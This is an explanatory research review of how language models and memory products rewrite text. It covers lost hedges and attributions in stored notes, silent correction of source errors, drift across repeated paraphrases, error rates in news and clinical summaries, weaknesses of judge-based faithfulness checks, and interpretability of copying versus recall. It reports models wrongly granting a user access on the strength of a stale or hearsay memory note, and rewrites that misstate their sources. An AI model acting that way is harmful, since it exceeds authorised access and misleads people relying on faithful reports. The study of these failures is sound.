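The same paper reports that mem0 and LangMem turned all five "hedged" remarks about Alice into confident facts, but none of the remarks contains a hedge. One reads, in part, "Alice made admin last Friday, anyway talk soon", which is casual but not tentative. These cases show that a note can make an offhand remark look official, but are weaker evidence that the products delete expressions of doubt.

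### What later models do with a note

A lost hedge matters only if it changes what the next model does. To test whether it does, Kwon had five models decide whether to grant Alice's requests for access, deny them or refer them to someone else. Her true clearance was "viewer", the lowest level, but a note in the context described her as an administrator. Kwon varied only the wording of the note. The table gives the share of requests that the models wrongly granted.

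| Wording of the note | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Attributed to "a user" | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Attributed to the "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Reportedly" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
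| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The mix of requests determined the 81% figure, because the models approved whatever an administrator may do. The word "probably" lowered the figure sharply, whereas naming an ordinary user as the source made almost no difference except for Claude Haiku. Kwon concludes that models respond to how confident a note sounds and not to where it came from. The test supports only half of the second point. A weak source rarely lowered the rate, but the test could not detect whether citing an official system would raise it, because a plain statement already produced the highest possible rate.

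"Reportedly" had no effect on four of the five models. Their explanations suggest more than one reason. In 18 of 19 approvals, Claude Sonnet's explanation acknowledged that the evidence was weak, but the model granted access anyway. Explanations from GPT-4o mini and Llama never mentioned the problem, and some restated "reportedly an admin" as "an admin". Other hearsay wordings had inconsistent effects. In a smaller test, "I heard" reduced Claude Sonnet's approval rate to zero but did not change Llama's. Across three hearsay wordings, GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested, granted only 5% of requests, while GPT-5.4 mini granted 41%.

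A note can keep its attribution and still mislead the model that reads it. Rewording the whole claim as tentative works better than attaching a marker. When Kwon told the extracting model to preserve the speaker's doubt, wrong approvals based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and the models still acted on notes based on confident statements.

### Notes that were true once

A stored note can mislead even if it was true when written, because the facts can change. Kwon wrote sessions in which someone mentions early on that Alice is an administrator and the conversation then moves on. By the time she asks for access, her clearance is only "viewer". When the session also reported the change, mem0 and LangMem both updated their notes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the change happened outside the session, both products still recorded as plain fact that Alice was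 an administrator. Claude then wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0's notes and 12 of 16 with LangMem's.

The notes in this test were faithful to everything the system had read, and they couldn't have recorded a change that nobody mentioned. A careful note could at least keep the date of the remark, to show a later step that the fact may need checking. Kwon writes that the stored fact carries no trace of its age, but mem0's note did give an approximate date for the promotion, and Claude still relied on it. LangMem's note read "Alice was promoted to admin last week", which will sound recent whenever a model reads it. Kwon didn't repeat the test with a store that kept the original words, so the test doesn't show how much the rewriting added to the problem.

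Giving the models a second source prevented wrong decisions more reliably than any wording did. When three models could also consult a staff directory that listed Alice's real clearance, they made no wrong decisions. The directory was always right in this test, but a real one may not be.

### Labelled fields and bracketed asides

Memory systems also compress notes they have already written. In a pilot with ten notes, Kwon had a model restore missing hedges before the notes were stored. It usually added them in brackets, and the next compression removed them. A few notes happened to have the source on a labelled line of its own, and more of those survived.

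Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested the difference properly. The hypothesis was that a compressing model keeps what looks like content and cuts what looks like phrasing, and that a hedge in brackets looks like phrasing. Kwon wrote 60 claims on subjects from medicine to scheduling, each in two forms with the same information. For Alice, these might be:

| Form | Note |
|---|---|
| Bracketed aside | Alice is an administrator (per a colleague; unconfirmed). |
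| Labelled fields | Alice is an administrator. SOURCE: a colleague. CERTAINTY: unconfirmed. |

A model then compressed each note, together with seven unrelated ones, into 25 or 12 words. A second copy of the model, which saw only the result, judged whether the claim appeared as established fact, appeared with a qualification or was missing. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the qualification in 30.3% of cases with labelled fields and 14.4% with brackets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it in 56.1% and 40.8%. Labelled fields did better than brackets for 37 claims and worse for 2 on Haiku, and better for 30 and worse for 8 on Sonnet.

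Labels were far from a complete solution, because at these limits Haiku dropped more than half of the labelled claims altogether. But with 25 words, it stored labelled claims as plain fact 11% of the time, compared with 28% for bracketed claims.

The labelled form differs from the bracketed one in several ways, so Kwon also tested some of the differences separately. The figures are changes in percentage points.

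| Change to the note | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding labels | +9.7 | +12.8 |
| Taking the source and certainty out of brackets | +6.7 | +12.8 |
| Putting them in full sentences | +12.5 | +0.6 |
| Adding an irrelevant sentence to the bracketed form | +0.8 | −10.3 |

Extra length didn't help either model, so the number of words in a qualification doesn't by itself determine whether it survives compression. Making the qualification more prominent did help, but the two models responded to different kinds of prominence. Full sentences had the largest effect on Haiku and almost none on Sonnet. The hypothesis about content and phrasing therefore predicts the overall result but doesn't explain it, because "looks like content" would have to mean something different for each model. Kwon doesn't claim that a single mechanism accounts for the results.

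In a separate test in Kwon's *FACTWASH*, two Claude models judged whether each of 44 notes would mislead a later reader. Claude Haiku missed 14 of the 20 notes that a human labeller had marked as misleading, and it explained some of its misses by saying that the note captured the "core fact". It apparently didn't count who made a claim, or how confidently, as part of that core fact.

Labels work badly when sources disagree. If the sales team names one office as responsible for a client and the account plan lists another, a single source field has to hold both sources. Three of the six claims on which labels did worst involved this kind of disagreement.

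Kwon's conclusions changed during the work, which partly affects how much to trust these results. The first version of the experiment used ten claims, all about office work. At the same word limits, it found a gain of only 3.7 points on each model, which could have been chance. Kwon concluded from this version that the effect disappeared when each claim counted as one observation, and that only some models showed it. Neither conclusion held with 60 claims. The paper lists nine of its own claims that Kwon withdrew, three of which had been the main claim in earlier drafts. Kwon then published a prediction before testing 60 new claims on Haiku, and the gain was 15.6 points.

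That replication makes the main effect fairly secure for tight word limits and these two models. The separate effect of labels is less certain. Scoring with a program that didn't use a language model showed almost no benefit from labels alone, though the program couldn't recognise most labelled qualifications. Kwon also wrote all 120 claims and was the only person to check the model's judgements by hand.

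### Notes that models keep revising

Some assistants also revise old notes whenever something new happens. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines this using lessons that models write for themselves after completing tasks, rather than reports of what someone said. These lessons can lose the conditions under which they apply, much as a claim can lose its hedge. In a simulated household, a lesson about moving an object interfered with a similar task in which the object had to be cleaned first.

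In the paper, GPT-5.4 solved 19 visual puzzles without notes, but its accuracy on them was 52.6% after ten rounds of updating notes from the correct solutions. The starting point of 100% exaggerates the decline because the researchers chose puzzles the model had already solved. A better estimate comes from a repeat with 33 puzzles and ten runs, in which average accuracy fell from 58.5% without notes to 38.5% after ten rounds.

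Newer models declined too. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without notes. With full control of its own notes, it peaked at 80% and then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without notes to 58%, then fell to 48%, so its notes still helped.

To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues limited what GPT-5.4 could do at each update.

| How the system kept its notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing notes | 43.2% |
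| Only added notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted notes, but never edited them | 64.0% |
| Only added notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept the original records | 76.6% |

They describe rewriting notes in place as the most damaging step. The figures don't clearly support this, since banning rewriting gained only 6.8 points when the model could still see its old notes, and hiding those notes gained another 20. Old errors seem to spread whenever a model reads its earlier notes while writing new ones, even if it never edits them. Every method did worse than keeping the original records, although these records take up more space the longer an assistant runs.

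### The telephone game

Researchers have tested language models with a version of telephone, the children's game in which players whisper a message along a line and compare the last version with the first. They give each model the previous one's output.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news item said that a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell from his vehicle and wrecked a car worth £50,000. With Thai as the other language, Llama 3.1 8B kept the figure of 50,000 throughout but changed what it referred to. By the tenth round, the driver had become a bus and the value of the car had become a $50,000 fine. By the fiftieth, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation, and by the hundredth, a small car was receiving it.

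By the researchers' measure, texts passed through Thai lost accuracy 2.5 to 5.5 times as fast as texts passed through French, probably because the models had seen less Thai in training. Chains that passed through four languages in each round lost accuracy about as fast as the weaker model's chains through Thai alone. After ten rounds of the four-language chains, a model judge found that only about 5% of the statements in the output still agreed with the original. The score had little room left to fall, and after a hundred rounds it was 4%.

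Other properties of a text settle more gently. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps with six models, which had to rephrase a text, continue it or take inspiration from it. They measured rudeness, positive tone, reading difficulty and length, but not factual accuracy. For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

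$$\text{final} = a + s \times \text{initial}$$

If $s$ is between −1 and 1, each further chain brings every text closer to the value $a/(1-s)$, which the researchers call an attractor. Suppose $a = 5$ and $s = 0.5$ for reading difficulty. A text that starts at 18 is at 14 after one chain and 12 after two, and further chains bring it closer to 10. The closer $s$ is to 0, the less the starting text matters.

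The level of rude language converged most strongly across texts and soon fell to almost nothing. An angry complaint that passes through several models may therefore come out polite, even if nobody asked for a change of tone. Rephrasing made texts converge less than the freer tasks did, and it largely preserved how positive they were.

Wording can also settle into a repeating pattern. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a sentence 15 times in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, and the results began to alternate between two versions. In one example, the models called the US Senate's filibuster a "safeguard" in one round, a "protection" in the next and then a "safeguard" again. Changing the prompt or the model between rounds didn't break the pattern.

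These findings seem to conflict with those of Mohamed and colleagues, whose rephrased news articles were still losing accuracy after 100 rounds. Randomness may explain part of the difference. A model that always gives the same output for the same input must eventually repeat itself if its texts can't grow without limit. Wang and colleagues came close to this consistency by generating ten paraphrases each time and keeping the most probable. When Mohamed and colleagues removed nearly all randomness from translation through French, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. Stricter instructions not to add, omit or change anything also slowed the loss.

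Neither measure restores what the first rewrites changed. The original filibuster sentence described 51 senators "steamrolling the opposition", and the model settled on versions that have them "dominating" or "overpowering" the minority. Certainty doesn't always settle. Belem and colleagues found that Claude Haiku's paraphrases of X-ray reports kept becoming more certain over five rounds. All the telephone experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and those that measured factual accuracy used only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Current models may well drift more slowly.

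## How reliable are model summaries, and can automatic checks tell?

Most experiments on rewriting used texts that researchers had altered or chosen to provoke errors, so their error rates don't show how often an ordinary summary goes wrong. In studies of more everyday tasks, error rates range from under 2% to 45%, largely because the studies count different things. For the BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists marked chatbots' answers to questions about the news. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors checked notes that GPT-4 wrote from medical consultations. Vectara, a software company, publishes a leaderboard that uses a detection model to score summaries of articles.

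| Source | Task | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC/EBU | Answer a news question and cite sources | A "significant issue" with accuracy, sourcing, opinion, added comment or context | 45% of answers |
| Asgari and colleagues | Write a clinical note from a transcript | A sentence that nothing in the transcript supports | 1.47% of sentences |
| Vectara | Summarise an article | A score below 0.5 from the company's detector | 3.3% of summaries for the best model at launch, 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro |

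### Answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) is an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. They also asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found a significant issue in 45% and a lesser one in another 36%.

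Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). An answer fails the sourcing test if the cited page doesn't support the claim or if it has no links at all. Gemini gave no direct links in 42% of its answers, and 72% of its answers had a significant sourcing issue. The other three assistants averaged about 18% on sourcing and 34% overall. A good part of the headline figure therefore comes from Gemini leaving out links, which is a fault but a different one from misreporting a source.

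Journalists separately rated whether each answer made clear what was opinion and whose opinion it was, and found a significant issue in only 6% of answers. In one answer to Czech Radio, Copilot presented as fact that NATO membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history", when the source was an interview with a politician, Alexandr Vondra. In another, Copilot presented the White House's account of how it had calculated its tariffs as fact, although several economists had refuted it. The 6% may understate how often assistants omit attributions, because some of the questions, such as how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup, involve little opinion. The rate also ranged from 1% to 17% between broadcasters, perhaps partly because their journalists applied the scale differently.

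Some of the errors look like cases where the model used its parametric knowledge instead of the source. In May 2025, Gemini described Donald Trump's re-election as a possibility, even though the White House page it cited had the correct information. Copilot named Francis as the current Pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer. The study wasn't designed to find causes, though, and other errors had different ones. Copilot relied on a 2006 BBC article when it reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. That answer may well have been faithful to its source, and a person who supplies the article to be summarised doesn't run the risk of the assistant choosing an outdated one.

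The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of its answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with problems separating opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%. The definitions changed slightly and the second round had only 237 answers, but a drop that large probably reflects some real improvement.

No newer round seems to exist. The EBU was still quoting the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The same article reports that 10% of people in a Reuters Institute survey now use chatbots for news. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test in which NPR and NewsGuard built queries from false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, but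 the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. The chatbots' results are encouraging about factuality but are only weak evidence of how faithfully the same chatbots would summarise the stories.

### Notes from medical consultations

Asgari and colleagues generated 450 notes from 25 transcripts of mock consultations, using 18 combinations of prompt and procedure. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

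The 1.47% rate is a share of sentences, and the average note had 29 sentences, so ten notes contained about four unsupported ones. The doctors classed 44% of these as major, meaning that they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. That is roughly one major error in every five notes. Of the unsupported sentences, 43% were inventions and 30% were wrong negations.

Omissions were more common, at about four per note, though the doctors classed only 17% of them as major. Asgari and colleagues report omissions as 3.45% of transcript sentences. The share of relevant information that went missing must be higher, because only clinically relevant sentences could count as omissions, while the total includes every sentence spoken.

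One procedure had GPT-4 extract a list of separate facts before writing the note, much as memory products do. It produced 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions, compared with 4 and 24 for a prompt that asked for the note directly. One of the best procedures produced 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions in 25 notes. Asgari and colleagues, who list the company Tortus AI as an affiliation, describe their best results as better than human, citing earlier research that found 1 error and 4 omissions per human-written note. This comparison favours the model, because they started with prompts from their own product and refined them on the same 25 transcripts that they used to measure the result. New consultations would probably produce more errors. The human figure also comes from a study that used its own counting method.

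The study sorts hallucinations into inventions, negations, errors of context and errors of cause. It has no separate type for a lost hedge, such as "possible pneumonia" in the transcript becoming "pneumonia" in the note. A doctor could have marked such a change as unsupported, but the published totals don't show how often this happened. The low rate is compatible with the frequent changes of certainty that Du and colleagues found, since most sentences in a note contain no hedge.

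Other medical studies report much higher rates. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such research, gives a range from 1.47% to 61.6%, the lowest being for the GPT-4 notes. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, models that summarised reports of clot removals in stroke patients had hallucination rates of 23–25%. Almost half of these errors concerned which side of the body the blood vessel was on. These short reports mention "left" and "right" often, so a model has many more chances to make this serious mistake than when it summarises a general conversation.

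### Hallucination leaderboards

For its leaderboard, Vectara gives each model about 7,700 articles, from news stories to technical manuals, and asks for concise summaries, with the instruction "Do not use your internal knowledge." Vectara's detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the leaderboard reports the share that score below 0.5. Refusals don't count as errors, but Vectara lists them separately so that readers can notice if a model improves its position by refusing to summarise hard articles.

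More capable models evidently don't always do better on this test. In the launch results from late 2025, a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Several models known for their reasoning, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were above 10%. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026) gives the newest figures, from a May 2026 snapshot, and lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 12.0%.

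A summary with one error counts the same as a summary with five, and the rate depends heavily on which articles are summarised. The rates rose when Vectara replaced its 1,000 articles with longer and harder ones, so figures from the two versions aren't comparable.

They also depend on the detector, which Vectara sells. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), co-written by Vectara employees, examines the limits of this approach and proposes an alternative called FaithJudge. Before a judge model scores a new summary, it reads several other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the errors. According to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), FaithJudge agreed with human markers much better than trained detectors did, and it gave error rates between 6.26% and 20.74% for models of that year. People must first mark errors in summaries of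 every article. Specialised texts may also be a problem, since *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* (2025) reports uncertainty about whether general detectors work on summaries of doctor-patient conversations.

Some leaderboards use the word "hallucination" for something other than unfaithful summaries. The Omniscience Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis asks factual questions and deducts points for wrong answers but not for "I don't know". It measures how well a model avoids answering beyond the limits of its parametric knowledge, so a model could do badly on it while summarising faithfully. Google's FACTS leaderboard is broader and includes tests with search tools. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that even the best models got about a third of the facts wrong on FACTS, but that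 figure isn't an error rate for summaries.

### Splitting a summary into claims

A single score for a whole summary doesn't show where the error is. Many automatic checks therefore work claim by claim. A model first splits the summary into short statements. For each one, a checker decides whether the source entails it, meaning that the statement must be true if the source is. The result is the supported share:

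$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{claims in the summary that the source entails}}{\text{all claims in the summary}}$$

The bridge sentence shows what this can miss. The source reads, "The mayor said the Sydney Harbour Bridge, opened in 1923, may close for repairs in May." A summary leaves out the attribution to the mayor and reads, "The Sydney Harbour Bridge, opened in 1923, may close for repairs in May." A typical check might go like this.

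| Claim in the summary | Matching words in the source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1923 | "opened in 1923" | Supported |
| The bridge may close | "may close" | Supported |
| The closure would be for repairs | "for repairs" | Supported |
| The closure would be in May | "in May" | Supported |

The summary scores 4 out of 4, the same as one that keeps the attribution to the mayor. By strict logic, the last three claims should fail, because "the mayor said it may close" doesn't entail that it may close. But a checker that matches content will pass them, and it is reasonable to treat the contents of most news articles as true. The formula also tests only the claims in the summary, so it doesn't penalise omissions of any kind, including the missing attribution.

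How the claims are extracted can make this worse. Xie and Ni (2026), in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, ask the extracting model for verifiable key facts, especially names, dates, numbers, events, locations and organisations. Hedges and attributions aren't on the list. An extractor that follows the list closely could strip "the mayor said" from a faithful summary, and the check would then have no way to distinguish it from a summary that had dropped the attribution.

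The same method is quite good at catching a silent correction, as long as the checker judges claims only against the source. If the summary gave 1932, the source would not support the first claim, and the score would fall to 3 out of 4.

### One changed sentence in eighty passages

A developer can skip claim extraction and show a judge model both texts, asking whether the rewrite preserves the meaning. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested whether such judges notice a change in how strongly a source states something. Kaliutau planted one change in each of 80 short passages. The change concerned certainty ("may" and similar words) in 40 passages, frequency or quantity (such as "some streams" becoming "all streams") in 29, and precision (such as "roughly 1.5 percent" becoming "exactly 1.5 percent") in 11.

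Each altered sentence appeared in two versions of its passage, one with the rest of the text unchanged and one in which Gemma 4 31B reworded everything else but copied the altered sentence exactly. Four judges then compared each version with the original, and they should have rejected every version. The table shows how many they approved, out of the usable verdicts.

| Judge | Rest unchanged | Rest reworded | Reworded, judge has checklist | Rise when reworded, same passages |
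|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 | 35.1 points |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 | 23.3 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 | 60.0 points |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 | 34.2 points |

No judge approved an altered sentence when the surrounding text was unchanged and then rejected it when that text was reworded. A likely reason is that a changed word stands out when everything else is identical but is easy to miss when every sentence differs, as in real rewrites.

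Sometimes a judge mentioned the change and approved the passage anyway. One source read "We often mistake familiarity for understanding", and the altered version had "always". DeepSeek rejected this when nothing else had changed, but when the passage had also been reworded, it approved the text and called the difference a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". Such explanations were a minority, and none of Gemma's 61 wrong approvals quoted both the old word and the new one.

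The checklist told the judges to check every factual claim, qualification, negation, frequency and causal claim, and to reject a passage if its certainty had changed, even if the gist was the same. This eliminated nearly all the wrong approvals except Gemma's. It is a simple fix, but the experiment doesn't show whether it also makes judges reject faithful paraphrases. The only acceptable texts in the test were copies of the source with a new heading, so a judge that rejected everything reworded would have scored just as well. Kaliutau recommends adding faithful paraphrases to find out how many the checklist would reject.

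In a review of 24 of the reworded passages, 20 had at least one possible change of meaning besides the planted one. The judges therefore had more reasons to reject these passages, which makes their approvals look worse. The checklist is also harder to assess, because a judge may have rejected a passage for an error that Kaliutau didn't plant.

One model did all the rewording, and each judge gave one verdict per passage. The judges were fairly small or fast models, so the size of the effect in larger judges is unknown. Five of the eight planned comparisons fell short of Kaliutau's own standard for completeness, mostly because of missing verdicts, but filling in the gaps could not have reversed any result. The passages were chosen to have a clear qualifier to change, so the results don't measure how often such errors get past a check in practice.

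### Why true sources hide silent correction

For a date, a faithfulness test checks whether the summary matches the source. If the source and the model's memory are both correct, a model gets the same mark whether it copies the date or writes it from memory. A benchmark of accurate articles can reveal a model whose memory is wrong or out of date, but not one that replaces errors with the truth, because the articles contain no errors to replace.

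Vectara forbids models to use their own knowledge, but its description of the dataset mentions no planted errors. A model could therefore break the rule throughout and lose points only where it added or garbled something. The problem also goes undetected when sources are uncontroversial. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have scored as almost perfectly faithful on a benchmark made up only of FaithConflict's confirming documents.

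Adding false sources solves this only if the judge doesn't have the bias that Sun and colleagues found in GPT-4o. A biased judge may pass a summary that changes 1923 to 1932 and fail one that keeps 1923, and these two mistakes can partly cancel out in the error count. For example, if 30 of 100 summaries silently correct a wrong date in the source article, a judge that passes 20 of those 30 and wrongly fails 15 of the 70 faithful ones will report 25 errors. That is close to the true count of 30, but 15 of the 25 summaries it failed are faithful.

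Adding a second judge can expose such problems, as it did for Kochelka and colleagues. Xie and Ni note that judges inherit the biases of their model family, and they have GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-Chat vote on each claim. Using models from two companies should reduce errors specific to one of them. It will help less with a well-known date, because both models have learned it.

Their system checks claims against Wikipedia and the open web as well as the source, and rewrites those that the evidence contradicts. This is sensible for a publisher who wants accurate news. But if the system received a faithful summary of the bridge article, it might well silently correct 1923 to 1932 itself.

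Developers can test a judge before relying on it by giving it sources with a planted error, each paired with two summaries, one that keeps the error and one that corrects it. They then know which summary is faithful without using another model. A judge that prefers the corrected summary isn't fit to measure silent correction, however closely its ratings match people's on ordinary articles.

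## How does the network choose between the text and its memory?

Researchers can plant an error in a source to see which date a model writes. To see how the network arrives at that date, they look inside open models as they complete a sentence with two competing endings, one from the text and one from training. In the account most of them use, some components raise the score of the word in the text, others raise the score of the remembered word, and the totals determine which word the model writes, without a separate step for comparing the two sources.

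### Copying, recall and a running total

The models in these studies are transformers, which process text through a stack of similar layers. At each token's position, the network holds a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer adds to the stream twice, first through an attention block ($a$) and then through a feed-forward block ($m$). Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, write the stream after layer $l$ as

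$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

An attention block moves information between positions. Each of its several heads assigns weights to the earlier tokens and carries information from the most heavily weighted ones to the current position. Some heads mainly copy. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes induction heads, which continue earlier patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, they make B more likely. In the bridge article, "1923" follows "opened in", so when the summary reaches "opened in", heads like these can raise the score for "1923".

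A feed-forward block works on each position separately. Another survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), explains that researchers often treat it as a memory made of keys and values:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_j f(x \cdot k_j)\, v_j$$

Each key $k_j$ is a pattern learned in training, and $x \cdot k_j$ measures how well the stream matches it. The function $f$ shrinks or removes poor matches. The block then adds the values $v_j$ to the stream, weighted by how well their keys matched. If the stream represents the Sydney Harbour Bridge and an opening date, some of these values should make "1932" more likely.

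This division is only approximate. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) found an attention head in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that can map countries to their capitals by itself. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2026) describes tests in which removing most feed-forward neurons hardly changed a model's predictions. That result is hard to explain if the model stores most of its knowledge in those neurons.

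After the last layer, the network converts the stream into a score $s$ for every word in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. With only two candidates, the probability of the year in the article is

$$P(1923) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_{1923} - s_{1932})}}$$

Suppose that copying leaves the logit for "1923" 0.8 higher than the logit for "1932" (treating each year as one token). The probability of "1923" is then about 0.69. The table shows two ways "1932" could become more likely than "1923".

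| Case | Score for 1923 | Score for 1932 | Probability of 1923 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying is ahead | 5.0 | 4.2 | 0.69 |
| Stronger memory adds 1.5 to 1932 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 0.33 |
| Something takes 1.5 off 1923 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 0.33 |

The last two cases give the same probability, so the output can't show whether the memory was strong or the copying was weak. When the scores are close, a small change can also alter which word the model writes. A model that always writes the highest-scoring word would switch from 1923 to 1932 as soon as the score for "1932" rose by more than 0.8.

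Because the stream is a sum, researchers can apply the final scoring step to the output of one head or layer and see which word scores highest. Much of the work below is based on this method, called the logit lens. It is less reliable in the early layers, where the stream may hold information in a form that the final step doesn't detect.

### Competing heads in small models

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models a false capital for a country, such as London for Poland, and then asked for the capital. They used nearly 63,000 combinations of country and city. They scored all 384 attention heads in the 1.4-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open model, and found one that strongly promoted the remembered capital. When they multiplied that head's output by −0.7, the model answered with the false capital 88% of the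 time and the remembered one 4%.

A negative multiplier reverses the head's contribution, which is a bigger change than switching the head off. The result shows that one head can control the answer, but it overstates how much the head matters in normal operation. Making the model give the remembered capital more often was harder.

Ortu and colleagues used a broader set of facts, with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The smallest GPT-2 repeated the planted word in 96% of cases. Attention blocks influenced the outcome more than feed-forward blocks did, and two attention heads accounted for most of the effect in favour of the true answer. These heads gave most of their weight to the planted word, "Google", and lowered its score without raising the score of "Apple". When the researchers multiplied the heads' weight on the planted word by five,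 the share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%. In this model, then, true answers resulted largely from a failure to copy the planted word, as in the last row of the table.

Ortu and colleagues also found that models chose the true word from memory over the planted one more often when the two words were similar. The 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia chose the true word almost 45% of the time for the most similar pairs, compared with 30% overall. This might help explain why assistants restored more names after soft swaps, which use a replacement close to the original, than after hard ones. But adding more noise to the soft swaps made little difference, which counts against this explanation.

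Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiment and confirmed its main results on the same two models. They also found that the true answer was GPT-2's top choice for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, when it was supposed to be the top choice for all of them. After they rebuilt the set, the share of true answers was still about 5%, and changing the two heads raised it to 46%.

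Changing the two heads worked well for prompts about vehicles and electronics, where the product's name often contains the answer, as in "Honda Aviator". These made up over half of the original GPT-2 prompts. In most other subjects, GPT-2 still usually gave the planted word. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, changing the most influential heads raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues couldn't tell whether more heads are involved in Llama or whether the logit lens had missed the important ones.

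Their most useful result for rewriting came when they kept the false claim but replaced the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone?"). GPT-2 then gave the true answer about half the time. This effect was about as large as that of changing the heads, though the set of prompts was partly different. The model copied the false claim more readily when it had to finish a sentence it had just read than when the wording changed. Paraphrases and summaries also change the wording around a fact, so this fits the finding that silent correction increases with compression. Rewording lowered the false word's score less in Llama and the larger Pythia, so the effect may be smaller in current models.

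### Unfaithful answers

A model can also contradict a correct source. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) studied whole responses that Llama 2 7B wrote from accurate documents, using responses in which people had marked unsupported content. It scored each response in two ways. The first measures how closely the meaning of the model's words matches the parts of the document that its attention heads weighted most. The second measures how much each feed-forward block changes the predicted words, as an estimate of how much stored knowledge the block adds.

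For 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the match with the document was closer when the response was faithful. The heads most strongly linked to faithfulness tended to be copying heads. Feed-forward blocks in the later layers changed the predictions more in unfaithful responses. When the researchers disturbed the copying heads or amplified those blocks, faithful responses became less likely, and the drop was larger than when they did the same to other heads and blocks.

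Errors arose more often because the model lost information its heads had retrieved before writing the word than because the heads gave too little weight to the right passage. A model can therefore attend to a date in the text and still write a different one. Sun, Zang and colleagues acknowledge that both scores are indirect. A feed-forward block can change a prediction for reasons other than recalling a fact, such as grammar, and the second score would count that as knowledge too.

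### Heads that change roles

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) sorted attention heads into "memory heads" and "context heads" and controlled models by removing one group or the other, though it noted that the heads might have other functions. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested whether these roles are fixed. Working mainly with Gemma 2B, a small Google model, they compared a single false sentence about a capital with a coherent passage that argued for the same false claim.

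The heads' roles often changed between prompts. When the conflict was a single sentence, removing any of four heads raised the probability of the planted capital more than removing any other head did. With the coherent passage, two of these four had the opposite effect when removed. Removing one of those two raised the probability by 0.13 with the single sentence and lowered it by 0.17 with the passage. What a head does depends on what earlier layers have added to the stream, so "memory head" describes how a head behaves on a type of prompt, not a permanent function.

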